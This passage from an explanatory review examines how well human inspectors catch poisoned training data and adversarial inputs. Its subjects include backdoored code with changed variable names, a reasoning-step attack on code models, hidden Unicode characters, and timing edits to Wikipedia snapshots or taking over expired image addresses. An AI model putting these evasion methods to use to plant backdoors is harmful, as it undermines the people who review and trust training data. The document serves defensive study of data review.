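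The figures make sense as the share of flagged functions that were clean, which is one minus precision. The third engineer's rate for the changed names was 95.65%, which is what 22 clean functions out of 23 flagged would give. Finding one of 15 poisoned functions also matches the reported detection rate of 6.67%. The second engineer's 95% fits 19 clean functions out of 20 flagged. The first engineer found no poisoned functions, so everything flagged was clean and the rate was 100%. One figure for the identical lines, 6.25%, fits 15 poisoned functions and one clean one. The figures for the varied lines fit this reading only loosely.

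On this reading, the second and third engineers wrongly flagged about 5% and 6% of the clean functions, and their d′ for the changed names was roughly 0.1. The second engineer flagged 20 functions and found one that was poisoned, while flagging 20 at random would find 0.8 on average. So the engineers were guessing, but they flagged only a small share of the functions.

The engineers spent much longer on the functions with changed names, about 20 seconds per function, compared with 7 seconds for the identical lines. Yang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01. The test they name, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, cannot give a p-value that low with three people per condition. Six times can be divided between two conditions in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. Still, every time for the changed names was longer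 than every time for the other two sets. The quickest engineer took 112 minutes over the changed names, and the slowest time for either of the other sets was 83 minutes.

Yang and colleagues gave every poisoned function the same false name or description, related to loading data, which complicates the comparison with real reviews. A reviewer who saw 15 unrelated functions with the same description should have become suspicious whatever the trigger was. In the quoted interviews, the engineers talk only about the code, so they may not have seen the descriptions or thought to compare them. If they did not see them, the 4.45% measures only how well people spot the changed names, and a reviewer with the complete training data could do considerably better.

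*SABER* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar rate for a different attack on programming tools. The attack targets models that turn a request into a list of reasoning steps, which a second model then uses to write code. In a poisoned sample, a reader sees asterisks around an ordinary word in the request, as people often add for emphasis, and a reversed comparison in the steps. For example, a request for the largest number in a list comes with steps that find the smallest.

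Three participants detected an average of 3.17% of the poisoned samples. They did considerably better against two older attacks, which insert a short, meaningless word into the request. Asterisks, like a logo on a bag in a photograph, give a reviewer little reason to object. The reversed comparison is a mistake, however, and a reviewer could catch it by working through the steps, even without noticing the asterisks, though this takes much more effort than skimming for odd wording.

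### Searching for copies

After the test, Yang and colleagues interviewed each engineer separately about how they had searched. The first engineer had been skimming the set with identical lines when a piece of code looked familiar. On rereading, the engineer found the same exception-handling statement in three places, then used a code editor's search tool to find every other function that contained it. The second engineer also searched for copies once a piece of code seemed suspicious.

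This explains both the perfect detection rate and the short times. The engineers only had to notice one repetition and use the editor to find the rest, so they didn't have to judge 15 poisoned functions one by one. An inspector who detects an attack this way can also filter the data, because the same clue leads to every poisoned sample.

The second step failed for the lines that were worded differently each time. The second engineer recognised some of them as suspicious but could not find others by searching, and had to read the code again. The engineers still found most of them, probably because a condition that can never be true looks strange to a programmer even on its own.

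The changed variable names removed both clues. The poisoned functions had no string in common that an inspector could search for, and ordinary code often contains a single odd name. The first engineer looked for a long time, found no pattern, and ended up flagging messy code. Many honest programmers also write messy code, which explains how an inspector could flag 20 functions and find only one that is poisoned. When Yang and colleagues explained the attack afterwards, the same engineer said that a reader would have to go through the whole program and keep all of it in mind.

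The film reviews show a similar division. Every poisoned review contained the same stray phrase, so a single search would have found all 20 copies. The students picked out reviews page by page and missed 22.1%. A phrase search would not have found the reviews with a conversational tone or choppy sentences, because those reviews share a style but no particular words. A topic falls in between, because searching for a politician's name would find most of the questions about him, but only a reviewer who already suspected that name would try it.

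Readers are also less likely to notice a repetition when the copies are far apart. In the engineers' sets, about one function in 25 was poisoned, so a reader would see three copies within about 75 functions, or nine minutes at the pace of the fastest set. If one function in 10,000 were poisoned, seeing three copies would take about 30,000 functions and 58 hours, and the reader would have to remember the first copy when the second appeared. The second and third engineers said that a lower poison rate would make the changed names very difficult to find. Software can look for repetition without relying on a reader's memory, and Yang and colleagues also ran automated detectors on the same code.

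### How much a few readers can show

Yang and colleagues used a standard sample-size calculator to settle on 375 functions, so that each set would represent the collection it came from. The calculator doesn't measure how well three engineers represent everyone who might review code. The 95% ranges below show how far the true detection rate could plausibly lie from each result. The counts for the film reviews and the two code studies are calculated from the published percentages.

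| What people had to find | Found | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A demand in capital letters (Chen and colleagues) | 33 of 34 | 85% to 99% |
| The same trigger as a suggestion to visit a website | 15 of 34 | 29% to 61% |
| A casual opening to an answer | 8 of 34 | 12% to 40% |
| Informal wording and slang (You and Lowd) | 50 of 140 | 28% to 44% |
| Changed variable names (Yang and colleagues) | 2 of 45 | 1% to 15% |
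| Asterisks for emphasis (Jin and colleagues) | probably 2 of 63 | 1% to 11% |

The ranges in the last three rows are too narrow because they treat every judgement as independent. Seven students made all 140 judgements about the slang, and three engineers made all 45 about the variable names. One unusually alert person could have changed either result a lot. The 20 reviews and 15 functions are also small samples of what an attacker might produce.

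The 45 finds out of 45 for the identical lines are weaker evidence than 45 independent successes would be, because engineers who noticed the repetition found the remaining lines almost automatically. The result is closer to three successes in three attempts, which is compatible with as few as 30% of engineers noticing the repetition.

Small samples cannot plausibly explain the largest differences, such as changed variable names being harder to find than identical lines, or the website suggestion being harder to find than the demand in capitals. But they make any estimate of the exact share of poison a reviewer would miss much less reliable, especially at the low poison rates where such an estimate would be useful. In a 2025 pilot with a poison rate of 1%, two of six experts found the one poisoned sentence among 100, and the researchers warned against drawing conclusions from so small a test.

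## Experiments with adversarial inputs

Researchers have tested many more people on adversarial inputs than on poisoned data. Several studies of adversarial inputs used more than 300 people each, while only three engineers searched the poisoned code and seven students searched the poisoned film reviews. The results on adversarial inputs are harder to apply to data inspection, though, because "fools people" can mean quite different things.

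Suppose a photograph of a cat has been altered so that a classifier labels it "computer". A person looking at it might notice the alteration, might see something other than a cat, and might guess the classifier's label, but doing one of these does not mean doing the others. A viewer could notice a strange grain over the fur, still see a cat, and have no idea how the classifier will label it. A reader could find nothing odd in an altered film review and yet mistake a favourable review for a hostile one.

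An inspector who notices an alteration can flag the input. If the alteration changes how the inspector judges the input, that judgement may disagree with the stored label. Guessing the machine's answer would help the inspector work out what the alteration was for. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes noticing an alteration from judging the picture differently. It counts an attack on a photograph as successful only if people give the altered picture the same label as before and rate it about as genuine as an original.

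### Altered reviews

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 short texts from three collections of film and service reviews. Nine published attacks had changed words in some of the texts until a model classified a positive review as negative, or the reverse.

Participants first read ten texts one at a time, five altered and five unrelated originals. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they also picked out the words that seemed changed. Participants then saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

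| Criterion | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: does the reader give the correct label? | 71.86% | 88.78% |
| Suspiciousness: does the reader think a computer altered it? | 60.33% | 21.43% |
| Detectability: what share of the changed words does the reader find? | 45.28%, or 52.38% when told how many | |
| Grammaticality: does the reader see errors that the original lacked? | 40.6% | |
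| Meaningfulness: how clear is the text, from 1 to 4? | 2.60 | 3.44 |

The suspicion rates give a d′ of about 1.05, slightly below the 1.2 for the warped traffic signs. People could tell altered texts from originals, but they missed two in five of the altered texts and suspected one in five of the originals. Suspicion ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack. People who used English professionally caught 64.6% of the altered texts, while native speakers and people with limited English each caught under 58%.

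The score for finding changed words should also be compared with chance. The share of words changed in each altered text ranged fairly evenly up to 40%, so someone who picked as many words as had been changed, but at random, would find very roughly 20% of them. Participants found 52.38%. The 45.28% figure is harder to interpret because participants could pick as many words as they liked, and it covers only texts they already suspected.

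Many alterations also changed what the review meant. If a favourable review now reads as hostile, a model that labels it negative has not really made a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. However, people also mislabelled 11.22% of the untouched texts, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. The changes in meaning came mainly from five of the nine attacks. For two of these, BAE and CLARE, readers chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

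The texts that changed readers' minds weren't the ones that looked most suspicious. Readers suspected only 50.6% of the BAE texts, compared with 63.9% of the texts from an attack called Kuleshov, but they still labelled 86.8% of the Kuleshov texts correctly. Swapping one ordinary word for another can reverse a review's meaning and still read naturally, while a clumsy synonym can look odd without changing the verdict.

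Unclear meaning was the best clue that a text had been altered. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear. They also suspected 21.43% of the original texts, so an altered text that reads well may be almost impossible to tell from an original. The attacks date from 2018 to 2021, and later rewording is probably smoother, like the plain rewording that You and Lowd's students almost always missed.

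The grammar results appear to be reversed. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors and 73.0% of those in which they saw none. People also seemed to see fewer errors when more words had changed, although a grammar checker found more. The attacks whose texts reportedly contained the most errors were also the ones that people said had added the fewest errors, with a correlation of about −0.9 across the nine attacks, calculated from the published figures. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues may have counted "yes" as a report of errors, which would explain all of these results. If they did, bad grammar was a useful sign of tampering, which is the opposite of what they concluded.

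### Characters that do not show on the screen

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that change single characters because people easily notice them and a spelling checker can often undo them. That is reasonable for misspellings, but some character changes are invisible to readers.

A computer stores text as a series of numbers, one for each character, and a font turns each number into a shape. The Latin letter "a" is number 97, and a Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most fonts is number 1072. The zero-width space, number 8203, is invisible. A language model's input is derived from these numbers, so the model may process a word containing the Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space as a different word, even though it looks normal to a reader.

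When two texts look exactly the same on the screen, a reader can only guess, so d′ is zero however careful or well trained the reader is. No experiment is needed to establish this. A program that checks the character codes can list every character outside the expected alphabet, every invisible character, and every word that mixes two alphabets.

Such a scan finds the character but doesn't show how it got there. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, some emoji contain them, and text copied from web pages often includes stray ones. A word that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters has fewer innocent explanations. A person still has to review the results, preferably in a display that marks the hidden characters.

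A web page can also contain whole hidden sentences, for instance in white text on a white background. A reviewer will miss them in a browser but see them in the extracted text, so reviewers should always read the text in the form the model will receive.

### Spotting altered photographs

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports an experiment on how large a change must be before people see it. In the experiment, 330 people judged photographs of birds. Each person saw ten original photographs and four altered copies of each, with pixel values changed by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The instructions included examples of an obvious alteration and a faint one.

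People almost always missed one-step changes. They noticed most changes of four steps or more, and over 80% of eight-step changes, which are about 3% of the full range. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false positive rate but don't give the figures, so d′ can't be calculated exactly. But people who hardly ever flagged one-step changes probably didn't flag many originals either, since the two look nearly the same. So the 80% is unlikely to come from people flagging everything, even though four in five pictures were altered.

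This seems to conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that inspectors missed most feature-only poison, even though one of those attacks allowed larger changes. But the bird photographs were seven times as wide and high as the images in that study, the viewers had just seen an example of the alteration, and they saw each bird in five versions. Dataset reviewers usually have none of these advantages.

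Two further tests from 2025 produced almost opposite results because the attacks were so different. *IAP* (2025) tested its own adversarial patch on 28 people with a background in machine learning. Each person saw an altered picture next to a clean one and was asked whether the left, the right, both or neither had been altered. They identified the altered picture 4.2% of the time with this patch and 94.5% of the time with a rival patch.

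The 4.2% doesn't mean that people did worse than guessing, because they could answer that both pictures looked clean, and presumably most of them did. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have been correct half the time. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) similarly gave people a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten possible labels for each picture. Without it, researchers couldn't have distinguished people who recognised a badly damaged picture from those who guessed correctly. Letting people decline to choose is also closer to the work of a reviewer, who flags something only if it looks wrong.

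Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that make larger but supposedly natural changes, such as changing a wall's colour. Each of 346 people rated 50 genuine and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. These tests and later attention checks removed 38 of the 128 people invited for the first attack, so the final group was more capable and attentive than an ordinary crowd.

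A study may find no significant difference between people's ratings of altered and genuine pictures simply because it was too small, yet researchers often cite such a result to claim that an alteration is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues instead required evidence that the two average ratings were within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks met this standard, and the model GPT-4o consistently flagged the pictures from four of them.

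This shows that the claims of invisibility were wrong, but not that a reviewer would catch most of the pictures, because two averages can differ clearly while many individual pictures remain hard to judge. People also had doubts about genuine photographs, which they rated only 0.92 on average in the test of the first attack.

### Alterations that sway people

An alteration designed for a machine can also affect human judgement, though only slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns. Participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The alterations changed pixel values by about 12.5% of their range, enough to be visible on the screen.

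Any visible noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested each alteration upside down as well, which kept the amount of noise the same but ruined its effect on the machine. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered to look like a dog to the machine, and have to call it a cat or a dog. More than half the time, they chose the animal that the alteration favoured.

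Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the alteration raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the upside-down control. They present this as their first experiment, but the numbers of participants match those of the 2018 study in total and for every pair of answers, so it appears to be the same data, not an independent replication.

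They also repeated the choice between cats and dogs with 50 new people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for altered pictures and 8.9% for the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may occur because changes this large cover details that people need to tell a cat from a dog.

Their main experiments avoided this problem by using much smaller changes and a different kind of question. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which copy looked more like a cat, or which looked more like a truck. Random guesses would match the alteration 50% of the time. Over all sizes of change, people's answers matched it about 5 to 7 percentage points more often.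 When pixel values changed by only two steps out of 255, people's answers matched the alteration 52% of the time, while those of a neural network that had not been used to design the alterations matched it 85.3% of the time.

An effect of two choices in a hundred is real but too small to matter to someone labelling pictures. It also appears only when the picture's true subject isn't an available answer. When participants had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps, so an annotator who sees an altered picture of an omelette will still label it an omelette.

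### Guessing what the machine will see

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict how a classifier had mislabeled adversarial images. They ran eight experiments, most with 200 participants, using five kinds of image. Some were altered photographs, and others were abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labeled as objects. In the first experiment, people saw a pattern with two labels, the classifier's answer and one chosen at random, and picked the classifier's answer 74% of the time.

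Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who did better than chance, which was usually between 80% and 98%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers objected that this share reveals little about how often people agreed with the machine. When people had 48 labels to choose from for each of 48 pictures, matching the machine twice was enough to count as better than chance. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average agreement for each experiment.

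| Pictures and task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 74.18% | 50% |
| Same patterns: machine's first or second choice | 61.59% | 50% |
| Same patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 10.12% | 2.08% |
| Same patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 9.96% | 2.08% |
| Coloured static: match one of 8 pictures to a label | 28.97% | 12.5% |
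| Altered handwritten digits: 9 possible answers | 16% | 11.11% |
| Photographs with noise in one corner: 2 labels | 73.49% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface: 2 labels | 59.55% | 50% |

People have some insight into the machine's answers, but much of it comes from ruling out implausible alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the abstract patterns and replaced the random alternative labels with plausible ones. For an orange curve that the machine called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the machine 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 49.8% for a separate group who saw random alternatives.

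The researchers chose the plausible alternatives to be difficult, so people may score higher than 28.5% with a typical list. But an inspector who finds an odd picture in a dataset has no short list to choose from. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new pictures of coloured static that a classifier confidently labelled as objects, and people matched them to the classifier's labels no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess the machine's answer when an attack makes tiny changes all over a photograph.

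The same limits apply to disguised speech. A recording can contain a command that a speech recogniser acts on while a person hears only noise. The listener can tell that the recording is odd but not what the command is, and many ordinary recordings are also noisy. Detection rates for pictures and text can't be applied to audio, because listeners have to play a recording from start to finish and can't compare two sounds side by side.

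### What an odd input tells a data reviewer

A reviewer who finds an altered picture or text in a training set has good reason to investigate its source, but does not yet have evidence of an attack. Developers add such inputs on purpose for adversarial training. Researchers also publish them. Fazlija and colleagues released 7,000 altered photographs, which someone assembling a dataset from the web could gather by accident.

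The alteration also doesn't reveal what the sample would do to a model trained on it. Most of the attacks in these experiments targeted models that were already trained. An altered picture of a cat labeled "cat" may help a new model resist the same attack, while the same picture labeled "computer" could teach the model to make the mistake. The reviewer therefore has to consider the label, the source and the number of similar samples as well as the odd appearance.

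Checking labels alone is a weaker test than asking whether an input looks altered. If the reviews in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey had gone into a training set with their original labels, readers would have disagreed with the label for 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals. That gives a d′ of about 0.64, compared with 1.05 for asking whether the text looked altered. The gap would probably be wider for photographs, because people can often see the noise while still agreeing with the label.

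A reviewer who finds nothing odd has only weak evidence that the data is clean. People almost always missed the faintest changes to the bird photographs, and they suspected altered reviews that read very clearly only slightly more often than originals. Finding one altered input may not help a reviewer find the others, because many attacks alter each picture or text differently. Hidden characters are easier to deal with, because a reviewer who knows a hidden character's code number can search the dataset for every other copy.

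## Real collections, where poison is rare

Poison made up between 4% and 50% of what inspectors saw in the experiments, apart from one small pilot at 1%. An attacker may need far less. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or about one in 400,000, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. Someone who looked at a picture every five seconds for 40 hours a week would see a replacement about every 14 weeks.

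### The low-prevalence effect

People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

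People might miss rare targets because they get worse at recognising them, or because they become less ready to report them. The sensitivity index d′ separates these explanations. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of the images with one where targets appeared in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one was 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval that includes zero (−0.11 to 0.37). So people could tell targets from harmless images about as well when targets were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

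The direction of the shift is well established, but its size is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that researchers did not publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues were also able to use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, because the rest lacked the necessary data. They expect a new study to find a shift between 0.10 and 3.50.

Those standard deviations describe differences between participants, so they don't translate directly into miss rates. The 2005 result gives a better idea of how the shift could affect data review. If d′ stayed the same, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% means the threshold moved by about 0.95 on the d′ scale. If the professional inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study had raised their threshold by the same amount, they would have caught about 61% of the label-feature poison instead of 89%, and at most about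 2% of the feature-only poison instead of nearly 14%. They would also have wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean photographs instead of 9%. The true drop might be smaller, because they were working at a poison rate of 10% and may already have made part of the shift.

### Feedback and other remedies

The low-prevalence effect depends partly on whether people get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose by about one standard deviation more in studies where people were told after every image whether they were right, although the interval is wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one.

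Without feedback, the effect can disappear. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people's threshold rose only when they received feedback. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback instead widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who never finds poison might similarly begin to flag harmless oddities.

This is mildly good news for data review, because reviewers can't get feedback on poison that nobody has noticed. But managers may bring the effect back if they insert control items and report the scores. If all the control items are ordinary samples, reviewers will learn that accepting everything earns a good score.

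*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and adding other, more common targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target.

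Later results are more encouraging. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reported in 2023 that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reported in 2026 that inserting extra test trials does too. One group reversed the effect in a mammography task by exaggerating how many targets people had missed. In breast screening, however, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

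A manager could try the bursts in data review by planting known poison in short practice batches. This would also help estimate the reviewers' detection rate, but only for the kinds of poison planted. Someone would have to remove every planted sample before training.

### Long sessions

When poison is rare, reviewers spend almost all of their time looking at clean data. Psychologists study this kind of work in vigilance experiments, in which people wait for brief, infrequent signals and typically catch fewer of them as the session goes on. Early vigilance experiments also found that making signals rarer changed people's readiness to respond but not their sensitivity, which agrees with the later work on visual search.

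The signals in vigilance experiments disappear, however, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) contrasts this with screening, in which the expert can study an image until ready to move on. Data reviewers can likewise look at a photograph twice or reread a sentence, so a decline measured with brief signals can't be converted into a miss rate for photographs or documents.

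Reviewers can still stop searching too early. Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, which determines how long a person searches an image before deciding that it contains nothing. This threshold probably matters more for long documents and code than for small photographs, because a reviewer who stops halfway has not seen the rest. The engineers who searched for changed variable names took about two hours to review 375 functions, and a single detection rate for the whole session can't show whether they did worse towards the end.

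### From luggage to training data

The low-prevalence effect makes people miss things they are able to see, so it matters most for attacks that inspectors caught easily in experiments, such as wrong labels, visible patches and stray phrases. It has little effect on detection of poison that looks exactly like clean data, since people miss that at any poison rate.

People in search experiments also know what they are looking for, while a reviewer of training data usually doesn't and has to find ordinary mistakes as well. When people in the 2023 study searched for several targets at once, they did better on the common ones and worse on the rare ones. A reviewer who finds a careless label in every twenty photographs and has never seen a backdoor trigger may start to look mainly for labeling mistakes.

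Poison may also be much rarer than the targets in these studies. Most of the conditions Caruso and colleagues counted as rare had targets in 2% to 5% of the images, and few went below 1%. Across the studies, the shift grew roughly in proportion to the difference in percentage points between the two conditions. By that rule, going from 1% to one in a million would hardly matter, because the difference is less than one percentage point. But if people respond to the odds of finding something, the same change could make them far more reluctant to flag anything. We can't tell from the existing experiments which is right.

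Signal detection theory predicts how an ideal inspector would perform. Suppose the inspector has a d′ of 2.6, as the professionals had for label-feature attacks, and aims only to minimise wrong judgements. If one sample in a million is poisoned, this inspector would catch about three in every 100,000 poisoned samples, because flagging more would add more false alarms than catches. Reviewers therefore need to be told that missing poison is much worse than flagging a clean sample, and somebody must have time to check what they flag.

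### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a real collection that people check for deliberate falsehoods, and it is also a source of training data. Its English edition supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) identifies its volunteers, especially those who patrol for bad edits, as its main defence against disinformation.

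Vandals on Wikipedia damage existing articles, often in obvious ways, while hoaxers write new articles about things that don't exist. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) describes vandalism as by far the larger problem and hoaxes as the subtler one. A hoax has no wrong label or strange formatting to give it away, and a reader who doesn't know the subject has to check whether it exists.

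Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied hoax articles from Wikipedia's entire history. Volunteers discovered most of them quickly, before they had much impact. A small number survived for a long time, and other websites cited them widely. Someone collecting training data from the web could therefore pick up the same false claim from several places, even after Wikipedia had deleted the original.

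In a separate test, people were not particularly good at telling hoaxes from genuine articles, and an automated classifier did much better. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes differ from genuine articles in their structure and content, in how the rest of Wikipedia connects to them, and in who created them. Volunteer patrollers can check all of these, which may help explain why they caught most hoaxes quickly while people in the test did poorly. A person reviewing extracted text for a training set sees only the content and perhaps some of the structure.

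These results are from 2016, before language models could write a convincing encyclopedia article in seconds. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), which introduced a newer collection of hoaxes, described research as still insufficient for meaningful progress in detecting disinformation on Wikipedia. Hoaxes are also an imperfect comparison for poisoning, because hoaxers want to fool people and so must include a claim that someone can check, while poison aimed at a model might consist entirely of true statements.

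### Corrections that come too late

Developers who train on Wikipedia usually use snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a vandal's edit is present when Wikipedia copies an article, it stays in that snapshot no matter how soon a volunteer removes it from the website.

Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this could happen, using edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Volunteers and automated tools reversed about half of the bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, but 32% of the reversals took more than an hour. Snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time edits to them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have placed edits in 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot if nothing else had interfered. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep any real attack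 well below that.

Of 35 Wikipedia editions in other languages, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The main reason is that smaller editions have more predictable snapshots, so the higher figures are not evidence that their volunteers are less careful. The exposure matters for models in those languages, which tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

The reversal times probably make human review look faster than it is. Carlini and colleagues assumed that each reversal corrected the edit immediately before it, which understates the delay when the damage was older. Their times also leave out bad edits that nobody ever corrected.

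Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing it. About 10% of vandalism would survive this delay, compared with about 50% for a delay of five minutes. The delay would not help with edits that look reasonable to volunteers.

### Pictures that change after review

Image datasets have a similar problem. They are often too large to distribute, or raise copyright and privacy issues, so their makers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead. Each developer then downloads the images separately, sometimes years later, and may receive something quite different from what a reviewer saw when the list was made.

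Website owners can change their pictures at any time. They can also let their web addresses expire, and anyone who then registers an address can decide what appears there. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of pictures on expired addresses in 2022.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired addresses |
|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% |
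| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of its addresses had expired before its release. Developers also keep downloading old address lists. During the period they monitored, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected.

The most direct protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The maker of the dataset publishes a hash for each picture, and the developer discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. This guarantees that the developer trains only on files the maker saw, but not that those files were clean.

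Rejecting every file that has changed since the dataset was compiled throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the files from 2018. The other 1.8 million had changed, often because a website had resized or compressed them. Reviewing them at five seconds each would take one person 2,500 hours. The reviewer would also need the originals for comparison, which many dataset makers don't keep.

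### Looking for tampering in public datasets

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already exploited expired addresses. They searched for websites that had changed owners and pictures since a dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one match among sites with more than ten pictures. A company that buys unused addresses had taken over that site and was answering every picture request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but their registrations had merely lapsed and their owners had re-encoded the pictures.

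They found no matching site in LAION-400M, although by August 2022 about 183 million of its pictures, or 45%, had changed at least slightly. They examined a few thousand sites, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none appeared malicious. Some still had the same owner, some were for sale and some had removed content.

The audit found many faults, but they were accidental. An advertisement with a caption about a mountain lake is bad training data, but nobody put it there to change a model. The label errors estimated in ImageNet and other collections are also careless mistakes, so those estimates don't measure how much poison the collections contain.

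Finding nothing malicious in a few thousand sites is also weak evidence about millions. About 4.2 million sites had at least one changed picture. If Carlini and colleagues had checked 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, as many as one in 1,000, or about 4,200 sites, could still plausibly have been malicious. Their search also covered only one way of tampering, so it would have missed an attacker who had owned a website from the start or had broken into somebody else's.

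### Confirmed attacks and the ones nobody found

NIST lists three real poisoning attacks. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it down after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to confuse its spam filter. In the third case, people submitted many similar but not identical ransomware files to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, so that the service would misclassify that family of ransomware.

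All three systems kept learning from new data that outsiders could supply. NIST credits none of the discoveries to a person reading a training set. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on large datasets collected from the web.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a more recent case that is harder to classify. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication about US government contracting, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with it. These citations show that the propaganda reached users, but they don't show that it poisoned a model, because many chatbots search the web while they answer and can cite pages that were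 never in their training data.

People have also found adversarial inputs in real use. Researchers looked through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, or 2.2%. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring pictures. Attacks were probably much more common among these pages than among all the pages the detector checked.

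The known cases are a biased sample because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. A chatbot misbehaving in public or a flood of millions of emails is hard to overlook. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase might never be discovered, and the experiments suggest that a person who read the poisoned samples could easily accept them. The list of confirmed attacks would therefore be short whether attacks were rare or were common but well hidden.

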